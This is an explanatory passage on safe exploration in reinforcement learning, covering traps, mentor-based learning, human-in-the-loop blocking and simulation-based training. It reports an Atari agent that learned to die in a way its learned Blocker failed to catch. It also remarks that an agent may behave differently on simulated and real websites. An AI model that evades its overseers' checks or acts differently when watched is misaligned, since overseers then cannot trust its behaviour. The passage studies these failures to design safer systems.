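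At the start, trying the unfamiliar action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the change never comes rises to about 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying. If the change was due at step 101, the agent will earn half the attainable reward from then on and never find out. Such an agent gives up the guarantee of eventual optimality, which Cohen and colleagues think is reasonable given what the guarantee requires. The theorem does not show that the agent is safe, and it may still walk into a trap that it considered unlikely.

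### Choosing by probability

AIXI's starting probabilities are an example of a prior, which assigns a probability to each world the agent might be in. Suppose the agent's prior in the two-button problem gives world L a probability of 90%. If the agent presses left, its average regret over the two worlds, weighted by the prior, is 0.1T. No other policy does better, so the average loss per step never falls below 0.1.

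Learning theorists call a prior learnable if some algorithm can make this average loss per step approach zero as the time horizon grows. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a research program on the mathematics of intelligent agents, uses a pair of worlds like L and R to show that traps make regret bounds impossible. A prior that includes both worlds is therefore unlearnable, as are priors that contain traps in general.

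There are exceptions when the agent has a safe way to find out where the traps are. For example, if a lamp above the good button lights up whenever the agent looks at it, and the agent knows this, it can look before pressing and lose almost nothing in either world.

When no policy can do well in every world, an agent can still choose the policy with the highest expected reward under its prior. This Bayes-optimal policy accounts for how likely each world is, how bad its traps are and how useful the information from each action is. If leaving the single button alone earns a reward of 0.5 per step, an agent that cares about the long run should press it only if the probability of heaven is above 50%.

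This natural fallback guarantees a good result only on average over imagined worlds. Kosoy notes that we observe only one universe. An agent that is 90% confident it is in world L acts rationally by pressing left, but it still loses everything if it is in world R.

Bayes-optimal behavior is also hard to compute. When there are no traps and only a few states, algorithms can approach it in a reasonable time. Kosoy writes that if traps are possible, even approximating it is NP-hard, including when the prior contains only a few worlds and none of them involves chance. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-hard problems that stays fast as the problems grow. Part of the difficulty is that the agent has to plan its investigation in advance so that no test destroys it in a world it has not yet ruled out, because it can't act on its best guess and correct itself later.

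### Exploring only where there is a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) begins with how people learn dangerous skills. A novice flying a remote-controlled helicopter lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down again, and stays low enough that it would still land safely if shut down. Skiers avoid slopes that lead into valleys with no lift back up.

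Moldovan and Abbeel turn this into a constraint on exploration. A policy is δ-safe if an agent following it, when recalled at a random time, can return to its starting state with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about the environment. The agent then picks the most informative δ-safe policy.

The agent needs a single return plan that works with high enough probability across all the environments it considers possible, because being certain that a way back exists is not enough. In one example, the agent is certain that one of two routes leads back from the place it is considering, but it has no idea which. Going there would lead it into another Heaven or Hell problem on the way home.

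Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel replace the constraint with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. They plan in a single averaged environment and subtract a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action will do. Any policy that satisfies the stricter constraint is δ-safe, but some δ-safe policies don't satisfy it.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2-by-1-kilometer area of Mars, modeled from an orbiting camera's height data. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. They judged success by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

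| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Even the most cautious rover learned more than twice as much. A version that planned in the averaged environment without the uncertainty penalty did as badly as the unconstrained one. These results are for a single area, but the safety constraint also led agents to explore more of the map in randomly generated grid worlds.

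The method does not eliminate risk, and on this terrain a guaranteed return was impossible. If each mission really had a 2% chance of losing its rover, a program of 50 missions would have a 64% chance of losing at least one. The algorithm also replans after every step, treating the rover's current position as its new home, so small risks can add up over a long trip.

It is also sometimes overcautious. In one grid world, a move had a 20% chance of cutting off the return, and the algorithm estimated the chance at twice that. More fundamentally, the constraint rules out good irreversible actions, such as removing a diseased organ, along with bad ones. An agent that must be able to return will never press a button that leads to heaven forever, even if it is certain of the result.

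The rover could explore safely because it had information about places it had not yet visited. It started with a map from orbit, and its simulated sensors measured the ground before it drove there. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a later method that also needs information from the start. Someone has to supply an initial set of safe states, and the method explores outward from them, taking only actions that it has established to be safe.

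### The missing information

A fast enough computer would solve any particular case of an NP-hard problem, but it would not solve the two-button problem. Even an agent with unlimited computing power and the best possible exploration method would have the same observations in world L as in world R when it had to choose, so it would press the left button with the same probability in both.

A hint would help. Suppose the agent receives a tip that names the good button with probability h, whichever world it is in, and follows the tip. Its expected regret is then

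$$(1-h)\,T$$

in both worlds. A tip that is right half the time is worthless and leaves the regret at T/2, while one that is right 99% of the time reduces it to T/100. A better algorithm might notice a faint clue that a worse one would miss, or find a safe test that a worse one would overlook. In realistic situations, this could make a great difference. But if there is no clue and no safe test, it has nothing to work with.

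Kosoy concludes that agents need prior knowledge to avoid traps. She does not consider this a strong assumption, because people have the necessary knowledge for any task a person can accomplish. The challenge is to get that knowledge into the algorithm, either by writing it down in mathematical form or by keeping a person involved while the agent learns. If the agent can ask a mentor what to do, guarantees are possible even in environments with traps. This works for surgery and driving, where experienced people know which actions are dangerous, but not necessarily for a task nobody has done before.

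## Learning from a supervisor instead of from the mistake

A senior surgeon shows a trainee which artery to spare, so the trainee doesn't have to learn by cutting it. An AI agent can learn about fatal actions in the same way if it has a mentor, meaning a supervisor it can ask what to do before it acts.

In an unfamiliar situation, the agent pauses and asks the mentor what they would do. The agent copies the mentor's action and records it. When it later meets a similar situation, it applies the recorded answer without asking. It learns from the mentor's choice rather than from a return, so the fatal outcome never has to happen for the agent to learn.

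### When the agent asks

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give an algorithm for deciding when an agent should ask a mentor for help. A default rule first predicts what the mentor would do. The agent then finds the nearest recorded situation in which the mentor chose that action. If its distance from the present situation exceeds a fixed limit, the agent asks.

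Suppose a program decides whether to order a biopsy for spots on X-rays. Its only input is the size of the spot, and its limit is 0.5 mm. The mentor is a doctor who orders a biopsy for any spot larger than 3.3 mm, but the program is not given this cutoff.

| Spot | Default rule proposes | Distance to nearest spot where the mentor chose this | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 mm | Leave | No record yet | Asks; mentor leaves it |
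| 3.1 mm | Leave | 0.1 mm | Leaves it |
| 6.0 mm | Leave | 3.0 mm | Asks; mentor orders a biopsy |
| 5.8 mm | Biopsy | 0.2 mm | Orders a biopsy |
| 4.4 mm | Leave | 1.4 mm | Asks; mentor orders a biopsy |
| 3.4 mm | Leave | 0.4 mm | Leaves it; mentor would have ordered a biopsy |

The program's default rule would have left a 6 mm spot alone, which might have killed the patient. The program asked the mentor instead, because the mentor had never left a spot close to that size alone. It made a mistake on the last spot, but a small one if danger changes gradually with size.

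Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. Let μ(x, y) be the probability that action y avoids a catastrophe in situation x, and let π^m(x) be the mentor's choice there. For any two situations x and x′, the assumption is that

$$|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

The constant L limits how quickly the mentor's advice becomes riskier with distance. If L is 0.01 per millimeter, using an answer from a spot 0.4 mm away raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.4 percentage points. The assumption also implies that the two choices are almost equally safe near the doctor's cutoff.

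The algorithm also asks the mentor at random now and then, even in familiar situations. It uses the answers to improve the default rule by giving less weight to candidate rules that disagree with them.

### Asking too rarely

An agent that acts well 999 times and then kills someone still scores well on average. To avoid this problem, Plaut and colleagues multiply the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding up rewards. The product is the chance that no catastrophe ever happens.

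Regret is then the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret, not just the average per step, to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, meaning that the fraction of steps on which it asks the mentor approaches zero. The agent never observes μ, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

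Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, if an agent's rate of asking its mentor falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. An agent that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate will therefore almost certainly cause a catastrophe in some environments.

To see why, suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. Divide the range into 30,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin flip determines which action is perfectly safe and which is slightly risky. With L = 1, the risky action's risk peaks at 1 in 60,000 in the middle of the section and averages half that. The mentor's answer in one section provides no information about any other.

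Over a million steps, an agent that asks the mentor 1,000 questions leaves at least 29,000 sections unexplored. It can only guess in those sections, and about half its guesses are wrong. It therefore takes about 480,000 risky actions, with an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 120,000, and has about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The mentor is certain to avoid it. With 100 million steps, 10,000 questions and a million sections, the agent's chance drops to about 4 in a million.

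The number of sections has to grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps. If there were as many sections as steps, each wrong action would carry so little risk that even an agent that always chose wrongly would have about a 78% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

### When asking can taper off

The agent in this proof fails because the mentor's answers follow no pattern. If the mentor's rule comes from a simple enough family of rules, the agent can learn most of it from a limited number of answers.

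One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the family contains a rule for every possible combination of answers. The family of rules "order a biopsy for anything above a certain size" has a VC dimension of 1, because we can choose a cutoff to get either answer for a single spot, but no cutoff orders a biopsy for the smaller of two spots and not the larger. In the proof above, every combination of answers across the sections is possible, so the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

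The Littlestone dimension is a stricter measure. It is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing situations one at a time, while keeping all the answers consistent with a single rule in the family. It is infinite for cutoff rules, because the opponent can always choose another point in the range where the learner is still unsure.

Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the rate of asking can approach zero if the family has a finite Littlestone dimension, or if it has a finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated in any small region. The biopsy program could qualify only under the second condition.

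The default rule keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking the supervisor in unfamiliar situations keeps the harm from each mistake low. The total harm is the product of the two, and it shrinks as T grows.

These are the conditions under which ordinary online learning works when mistakes are harmless. With a mentor and local generalization, an agent can therefore learn in the same settings even under the threat of catastrophe. But it has to know the family of rules in advance, and without local generalization even the simplicity conditions would not be enough, because a single departure from the mentor's choice could be certain death.

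### Earning a reward as well

Avoiding catastrophe is of limited use if the agent achieves nothing else. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's paper left open whether an agent that gets only one attempt can also earn a high reward in an environment with irreversible actions while asking its supervisor for help less and less often.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, shows that under certain assumptions an agent can learn from a mentor instead of from irreversible mistakes. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent that ends up in hell when the mentor would have gone to heaven falls short by nearly all of the mentor's reward.

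The proof uses three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. It begins with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's choices and receives the right answer after every step.

The first reduction lets the algorithm learn from feedback on only a random sample of steps. If it gets feedback on k of T steps, its expected number of mistakes is at most T/k times the limit for k steps with full feedback. For example, if it makes at most 5 mistakes in 1,000 steps with full feedback, then it makes at most 500 on average in 100,000 steps with feedback on 1,000 of them.

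The second reduction adds the check for unfamiliar situations. If the agent acts alone only when it is within a distance ε of a relevant answer, each mistake reduces safety by at most Lε. If Lε is 0.00001, 500 mistakes reduce safety by at most 0.005 in total.

The third reduction keeps the algorithm unchanged and shows that it also earns a high reward. An agent that rarely makes a consequential mistake will reach states about as good as the mentor's. If the total safety cost is at most δ in every environment that fits the assumptions, the agent's reward falls short of the mentor's by at most (T + 1)δ. Here that bound is about 500 out of a possible 100,000.

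Keeping mistakes cheap requires a small ε, and a small ε requires many questions. Covering a line of length 1 at intervals of 0.1 takes about 10 answers, but covering a ten-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes about 10 billion. If n numbers describe each situation, the guarantees for both regret and questions grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rate of asking falls to one step in ten after 10^(2n+2) steps. That is 10,000 steps when n = 1, 100 million when n = 3, and 10^22 when n = 10. At one step per second, 10^22 steps would take far longer than the age of the universe.

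These figures come from worst-case guarantees, so an agent might need far fewer questions in practice. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting it with a set of recorded examples so it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computation.

### Learning more than the mentor knows

An agent that imitates its mentor has no guarantee of doing better than the mentor. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) allows the agent to do better. At any step, the agent can let an advisor choose the action. The agent starts with a finite list of possible environments, each with a finite number of states, and uses its observations to work out which one it is in.

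Kosoy's advisor must avoid fatal actions and have some chance of choosing the best one, but can otherwise be mediocre. An earlier version of the approach required the advisor to choose the best action more often than any other, but *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* weakened this condition. If an advisor chooses the best action 10% of the time and harmless but inferior ones otherwise, the agent can learn from those choices that all these actions are safe. It can then compare their rewards by ordinary trial and error.

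Plaut and colleagues point out that if the number of states is finite, an agent with enough time can ask about all of them. Kosoy's bound on regret also grows in proportion to the number of states, which makes it a weak guarantee for an agent that never sees the same camera image twice.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that uses a set of world-models to predict the results of its actions. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 in every model, and an untried action gives 1 in some models and 0 in others. The untried action's worst case is 0, so the agent prefers the familiar one. A single parameter controls how many models the agent considers, and therefore how pessimistic it is.

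Such an agent would have little reason to try anything new, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that its expected reward comes to match or exceed the mentor's, while the probability of deferring approaches zero. Making the agent pessimistic enough also brings the probability that it avoids causing unprecedented events as close to 1 as the designer likes. These events include disasters, even if nobody has defined "disaster" for the agent.

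| | Plaut and colleagues | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent starts with | A family of rules that includes the mentor's | A finite list of environments | A collection of world-models |
| Possible situations | Infinitely many | Finitely many | No finite limit |
| Mentor | May be mediocre, but limits the result | Always safe and sometimes optimal | A human or a policy known to be safe |
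| Reward in the long run | Close to the mentor's | Close to the best possible | At least close to the mentor's |

The entries in the last row are not quite comparable. Plaut and colleagues point out that Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee does not count losses from earlier mistakes. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that nobody could compute their agent's choices except with a very simple set of models. They present the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

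The same caution would keep a pessimistic agent from causing an unprecedented success. If the best available action is one that nobody has ever taken, the caution behind the safety guarantee makes the agent less likely to take it.

### A human who blocks mistakes

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested a setup where the agent doesn't have to decide when to ask. A human watched every frame of an Atari game and saw each action before it took effect. If the action was catastrophic, the human substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After 4.5 hours, a neural network trained to imitate the human's decisions, called the "Blocker", took over supervision for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

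Dying in a video game harms nobody, so the researchers chose certain events to count as catastrophes: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. An agent without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

With supervision, the agents caused no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, supervision cut the death rate by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

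An earlier version of the Blocker had done worse. In Road Runner, a player who dies at the right moment can repeat the easy first level and score more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could go to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger because the position looked unlike those in its training data. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without supervision. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data, and the retrained Blocker reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20.

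Other agents received large penalties for catastrophes but had no Blocker once the human stopped watching. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the network kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after an agent mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The agent had to cause occasional catastrophes to relearn how bad they were.

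The human's working time is the time per frame, multiplied by the number of frames per catastrophic action and the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For Pong, this was

$$0.8 \text{ seconds} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

The total was this low only because an untrained agent attempts catastrophic actions so often. After training, the Pong agent attempted one about every 100,000 frames. At that rate, a human would have to watch for about 110 days to collect 120 examples. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the ledges it could fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching it would take at least a year. They concluded that the method would not scale without major improvements, such as letting the human take a break while the agent is far from danger.

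### Robots that call for help

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that call a human only when stuck. In the simulations, a robot arm could knock a mug out of reach or drop a peg off a table, and a running robot could flip onto its back.

PAINT trains a classifier to recognize states from which the agent cannot recover. When the classifier predicts that recovery is unlikely, the agent requests a reset. A human then resets the environment and labels the states since the last reset. Every state that follows an irreversible state is also irreversible, so the human only has to find the first one. With binary search, this takes about 15 labels for 25,000 steps. PAINT gives irreversible states a lower reward than any the task can give, so the agent learns to avoid them.

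The mug task took 80 resets and the peg task 124, or about one every 25,000 steps. In a maze with trenches, 3,260 labels were enough to cover 200,000 states, whereas earlier safe-learning methods needed a label for every state.

In each of these tasks, however, the agent entered the states it was learning to avoid. These states were irreversible for the robot, but a person could reset it, so training could reinforce the outcome directly. In the maze, the agent learned faster when it moved randomly after getting stuck, because this gave it more examples of irreversible states. PAINT reduces the work of repairing mistakes, but it does not help when even one mistake is unacceptable.

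Both sets of experiments are older than today's language-model agents, which can run commands and use other software. Plaut and colleagues listed applications to large language models as future work when they presented their first theorem in 2025.

### When asking does not help

A supervisor has to answer before it is too late. The theorems assume that the environment pauses while the agent asks for help. Saunders and colleagues had to slow the games down, and their human supervisor still needed 0.8 seconds per frame. A car at 100 kilometers per hour travels 22 meters in that time. The experiments also included only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment. A player who loses a point in Pong may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier, and a supervisor who steps in just before the point is lost can't undo it.

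The agent also has to recognize when it needs help, so its measure of similarity has to reflect differences in danger. Plaut and colleagues consider the possibility that the risk of cancer jumps sharply for spots larger than 3 mm. A program that compared spots by size alone would treat 3.0 and 3.1 mm as nearly the same and not ask for help. They answer that a better description would put the two spots far apart, and that the agent needs only a way to measure these distances, not the description itself. But their proof requires the distances to be exactly right, and they acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is a major open problem. An agent that runs commands on a computer could face the same problem, since two folders may have almost the same name when one is safe to delete and the other holds the only backup.

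The Road Runner agent shows how reward can make this problem worse. Its training favored any behavior that earned more points, including dying in ways the Blocker did not recognize. An agent trained this way is more likely to end up in situations its supervisor misjudges.

Finally, the mentor has to know the answer. Plaut and colleagues' theorems measure regret relative to the mentor, so an agent with no regret can still cause a disaster. If a mentor makes a fatal mistake once in 100,000 steps, an agent that copies the mentor perfectly has only about a 14% chance of surviving 200,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues write that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

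If nobody has ever faced the situation, the mentor may be guessing too. A mentor who has never seen the two buttons of the "Heaven or Hell" problem has a 50% chance of choosing the right one, and so does an agent that asks. But the mentor may still have useful knowledge from elsewhere. Before the first atomic bomb test, a mentor would have had no earlier explosion to learn from, but could have calculated whether the atmosphere would ignite. The quality of that advice would have depended on how well physics from other experiments applied to a bomb.

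## Practicing in simulation

Physicists could calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere without causing that disaster. Simulators, which are programs that compute what would follow from an agent's actions, extend this idea to learning by trial and error. An agent can take a fatal action in a simulator, receive the penalty and start again.

For the robot on the table, the simulator stores the robot's position and speed, the shape of the table, and equations for how wheels grip and objects fall. At each step, it computes the image the robot's camera would record. The policy picks an action, and the simulator uses the equations to calculate where everything will be perhaps a hundredth of a second later. After each episode, the training program updates the policy and resets the robot by restoring the starting values.

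Simulation also saves time. If a real crossing takes 30 seconds and carrying the robot back takes another 30, a million episodes take almost two years. A computer that runs 1,000 simulated tables at ten times real speed finishes a million 30-second crossings in 50 minutes.

The simulator meets all the requirements for direct reinforcement. The robot takes the action, the training program scores the fall, and the same situation will come up again. But the fall that changes the policy is simulated, so the robot's behavior on a real table is still generalization, and it depends on how closely the simulated table resembles the real one.

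### Training on many different tables

The friction between wheel and table is easy to get wrong in a simulator. A robot that drives toward the edge at 0.7 meters per second and then brakes will slide about 4 cm if the friction coefficient is 0.6, and about 8 cm if it is 0.3. In a simulator with the coefficient fixed at 0.6, the robot can learn that a 5 cm margin is safe, but the same policy sends it over the edge of a polished table where the coefficient is 0.3.

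Domain randomization addresses this by changing the simulator from one episode to the next. The program might pick a random friction value between 0.2 and 0.9, and also vary the robot's weight, the lighting and the delay before the motors respond. The policy starts each episode without information about which table it is on, so it earns a high average return only by doing well on most of them. It may learn to keep a wide margin on every table. If it has a memory, it may also learn to brake once early on and use the length of the slide to judge how slippery the table is. If the real table falls within the simulated range, it is similar to the thousands of variations used in training.

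A robot trained on a wide range of friction values will be slow on felt, because it has to be safe on ice too. Randomization also covers only the quantities that someone chose to vary. If no simulated table wobbles, the robot gets no practice on wobbly ones, however many friction values it trains on.

### A drone that beat champions

Engineers can also measure how the simulator differs from reality and correct it. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues did this for Swift, a drone that raced three human champions (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). Racing drones reach more than 100 kilometers per hour, and a small error can cause a collision that ends the race.

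Kaufmann and colleagues trained Swift's control policy, a small neural network, in simulation, rewarding it for progress toward the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view. They warn that a policy trained purely in simulation performs poorly on a physical drone unless engineers account for differences between simulated and real motion and for errors in the drone's position estimates that the simulator does not reproduce.

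They therefore flew a simulation-trained policy around the real track while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's exact position. They measured the perception errors by comparing these recordings with the drone's own estimates, and the motion errors by comparing the recordings with the simulator's predictions. The perception errors looked random, so they fitted a statistical model that generates random errors with a similar pattern. The motion errors were largely repeatable, so they predicted each one from the most similar recorded moments. They added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy further.

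Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, each of whom had practiced on the track for a week. It also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human time. Its advantages included a reaction delay of 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, but its camera refreshed only a quarter as often as theirs.

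Swift lost ten races, four by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate, and two by being slower. Its policy received no information about the opponent, so it flew just as aggressively when it had a safe lead as when it was behind. It was not trained to recover from a crash, whereas the human pilots could hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still worked. Swift's perception system also depended on the track looking as it had during training, so a change in lighting could make it fail.

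Swift's success is good evidence that practice in simulation can transfer to a fast physical task with little room for error. But the corrections came from flights on the same track as the races, and Swift flew 483 timed laps there in a week. Kaufmann and colleagues could risk these flights because a crash would destroy only a drone.

### Making a rare failure common

A simulator does not by itself solve the problem of rare events. If failures are as rare in the simulator as they are in reality, the agent still has to wait for them. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of independent samples N needed to estimate a failure probability μ with a relative error below ε:

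$$N > \frac{1-\mu}{\mu\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion failure with an error of 10% takes 100 billion simulated episodes if they are sampled at random. At 1,000 episodes per second, that is more than three years of simulation.

Importance sampling gets around this by making failures frequent in the simulator and then correcting for it. Suppose an episode x has probability p(x) in reality, and the engineers generate it with probability q(x) instead. They multiply its result by the ratio of the two. If f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from N episodes is

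$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, f(x_i)$$

Suppose a self-driving car can crash only if it is on ice and the truck ahead brakes hard. Each condition occurs independently on one trip in 1,000. Engineers don't know how often the car would crash when both occur. They set the simulator so that each condition occurs on half of the simulated trips.

| | True probability | Simulated probability | Ratio |
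|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Truck brakes hard | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Both | 0.000001 | 0.25 | 0.000004 |

They run 1,000 trips. About 250 include both ice and a braking truck, and the car crashes in 100 of these. Each crash counts as 0.000004 of a crash, so the estimated crash rate is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.000004}{1{,}000} = 4 \times 10^{-7}$$

or one crash in 2.5 million trips. The standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Reaching the same precision with natural conditions would take about 280 million trips.

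Engineers can use the same ratios in training. Suppose a crash counts as a loss of 1,000,000 and the car crashes on a tenth of its simulated trips. Without the ratios, the car may learn not to drive at all. With them, each crash counts as a loss of 4, and the average loss per trip is 0.4, as it would be in reality. The ratios matter less once the car is already on ice behind a braking truck, because the best response is the same whether that situation is common or rare. The car can therefore practice that response as often as the engineers like.

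In this example the engineers already know which conditions to make frequent. When engineers don't know, they can train a second agent to find them. This agent controls the ice, the truck and whatever else is uncertain, and earns more reward when the first agent fails. Xu, Huang and colleagues tried this in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021), using a small grid world where an agent could run into moving lava. The failure rate was about 0.4%. Their method's estimate of that rate converged after 552 episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for ordinary sampling.

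Corso and colleagues tested a harder case, a program that balances a pendulum against random pushes. With pushes of a few fixed strengths, the pendulum fell in about 1 episode in 40,000. They gave each method 50,000 episodes, enough for ordinary sampling to produce just over one fall on average. Ordinary sampling's estimates of the fall rate were off by 99% of the true value, while those from their best method, which learned four different ways of pushing the pendulum over, were off by 11%.

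When the pushes could have any strength, a version that learned only one way of pushing tended to find falls to one side and miss falls to the other, so its estimates were about half the true rate. The ten runs agreed closely on this wrong answer, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. Importance sampling is accurate on average only if the simulator has some chance of generating every kind of failure that can really happen. Corso and colleagues also report that their methods failed when the second agent had to control many quantities at once.

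### Traffic that attacks

Real traffic has many variables, since every nearby driver can brake, accelerate or change lanes at any moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to cause crashes with a self-driving car. These vehicles usually behave as human drivers do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in.

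Feng and colleagues removed uneventful moments from the training data, because they add only noise to the gradient, and joined the remaining moments together. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Proximal policy optimization learned to cause crashes when trained on the remaining 0.7%, but made no progress when trained on all the time steps.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the self-driving car crashed in about 1 in 6.3 million drives of 400 meters in natural traffic, and in about 1 in 310 in hostile traffic. Each crash in hostile traffic was therefore weighted, on average, as about a 20,000th of a crash in natural traffic. Reaching the required precision took 91,000 drives instead of 190 million. To check the method, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million drives in natural simulated traffic. The reweighted results agreed with these on the rate, types and severity of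 crashes.

They then put a real car on two test tracks and had it react to virtual traffic, so collisions caused no damage. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each.

This is strong evidence that reweighting works when the probabilities are right. But the check compared one simulation with another, and the natural traffic was a model built from recordings. That model covered vehicles and road layouts but left out weather, roadworks and much else. Feng and colleagues also used hostile traffic only to test cars, leaving training with it for later work.

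### Practicing on predictions

A world model is a simulator that a neural network learns from recorded experience, whereas a conventional simulator runs on equations that people write. A world model for driving, for example, takes the latest camera image and the driver's action and generates the next image, which it then uses to generate the one after. An agent can practice on these predicted consequences as it would in a conventional simulator. Errors can build up because each prediction starts from the one before. If every step had a 1% chance of introducing a serious error, only about 37% of 100-step episodes would be free of one.

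Waymo (2026), Alphabet's self-driving car company, announced a world model that generates both camera images and lidar, the laser measurements its cars use to judge distance. Waymo adapted the model from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. Engineers can describe a scene in words, place other road users in it, or replay a recorded drive with a different action to see what would have happened.

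Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, but some events are almost impossible to record at scale even over that distance. The company's examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Because Genie 3 learned from videos of many other things, the new model can generate situations that no Waymo car has recorded. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the company is using these simulated worlds to train its driving technology on such cases.

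This lets a car practice events that have never happened to the fleet. But Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how accurately the model predicts rare events, or for how much practicing them improves driving. Videos contain plenty of evidence about what elephants look like and how they walk, but much less about how a particular car handles in half a meter of water.

Generating an event in simulation also doesn't show how likely it is in reality. Waymo can use the elephant scene to train and test how the car responds to an elephant in front of it, but to turn simulated crashes into a crash rate, engineers need to know how often real elephants wander onto the road.

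### Copies of computers and imitations of people

For an AI agent that works on a computer, part of the simulation can be nearly perfect. Engineers can copy a company's server onto an isolated machine, and the copy responds to commands as the original would because it runs the same software. On the copy, the agent can delete its own training program and every backup, receive a penalty, and try again after the engineers restore the deleted files.

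The copy does not contain the people and outside services that the agent deals with, so if the agent sends an email, something has to produce the reply. A second language model can play the recipient, a bank, or software that nobody has built for the test. ToolEmu (2023) uses a language model this way to look for dangerous behavior in agents. DreamGym (2025) uses one to generate practice for training agents by reinforcement learning.

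Using a model to simulate the environment makes it easy to set up situations that would be expensive or harmful to arrange in reality. But a model simulating a bank produces plausible replies, which may not be correct. If the simulated bank allows a transfer that empties an account and records a loss, but the real bank would block it, the agent learns to avoid a disaster that could not have happened, which does little harm. If the simulated bank blocks the transfer but the real bank would allow it, the agent may learn that attempting such a transfer is harmless.

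Developers can check some of this practice against reality. If an agent has practiced booking flights on imitation websites, they can have it book a thousand real flights and count the mistakes. They can't test how it handles emptying a bank account this way, because the loss would be irreversible. An agent that can tell an imitation from a real website may also behave differently on each.

### Mistakes that training amplifies

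A simulator contains only the causes its builders or its data supplied. In the ice example, suppose 1% of trips involve ice, not the 0.1% the engineers assumed. The true crash rate is then ten times their estimate. Running more simulated trips would make the estimate more precise but not more accurate.

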